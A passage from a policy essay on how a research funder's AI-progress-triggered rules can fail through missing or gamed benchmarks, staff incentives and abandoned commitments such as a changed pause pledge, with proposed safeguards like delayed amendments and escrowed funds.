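### How rules fail, and what to do about it

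A rule stops working when the measure it depends on does. Benchmarks saturate, and Epoch has already changed the statistical model behind its index. People may treat a missing number as good news. Each line of the sheet should name a substitute measure and require a period when both the original and the substitute are available. If two readings in a row are missing, the analyst should open the same inquiry as for an alarm.

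The funder should also keep its own copy of the raw scores, so that it can rebuild the series if a website disappears. Similarly, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) says governments can hire outsiders for some of the measuring but should keep the shared datasets and search tools themselves.

A measure can also fail because people try to score well on it. RAND's report describes how Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking based on users' preferences. Meta had tuned that version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the released model. In another case, OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results.

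The same thing could happen inside a funder's own portfolio. The standing team of five would gain ten colleagues if a rival system were promoted to grade 3, so it has a reason to grade generously. The heads of the deep learning programmes have a reason to grade harshly, so neither group should do the grading. The panel can publish the standard but keep the three test domains secret until a developer has submitted a finished system.

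People and organisations can abandon commitments they have made when they come under pressure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A rewritten version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

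A serious argument for the change is that a careful developer that pauses alone may let less careful ones take the lead. But people were already making that argument in 2023. If Anthropic had made the original pledge depend on what its competitors did, outsiders would have known how much to rely on it. Dropping the pledge did not rule out all pauses, since Anthropic suspended its riskier RL environments that summer.

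A research funder faces less commercial pressure, but it will hear from grantees who don't want to move and from board members reacting to news of a breakthrough. It can make the rule harder to abandon by delaying any amendment for six months and by barring changes to a trigger once its indicator is more than halfway to the trigger value. The sheet should also list the conditions that would justify dropping the rule, such as a collapse in the funder's income.

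Simonson and Staw's other two remedies apply to the staff. The board can judge programme heads on whether they followed the sheet, whatever happens to deep learning afterwards. It can also guarantee two years' funding to any team that moves, so that admitting a programme has lost its value doesn't put anyone's job at risk.

The funder could make a stronger commitment by giving up control of some of the money. It could deposit $5 million with another foundation under a contract that requires the foundation to spend it on the first additional team if the panel confirms a trigger. However, a mistaken confirmation would also release the money. If the right share for successors were 5 percent and the mistake raised it to 15 percent, the funder would lose about as much value as from a 5 percent budget cut, or $2.5 million a year, for as long as the mistake lasted. It would also lose work in moving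 the team out and back.
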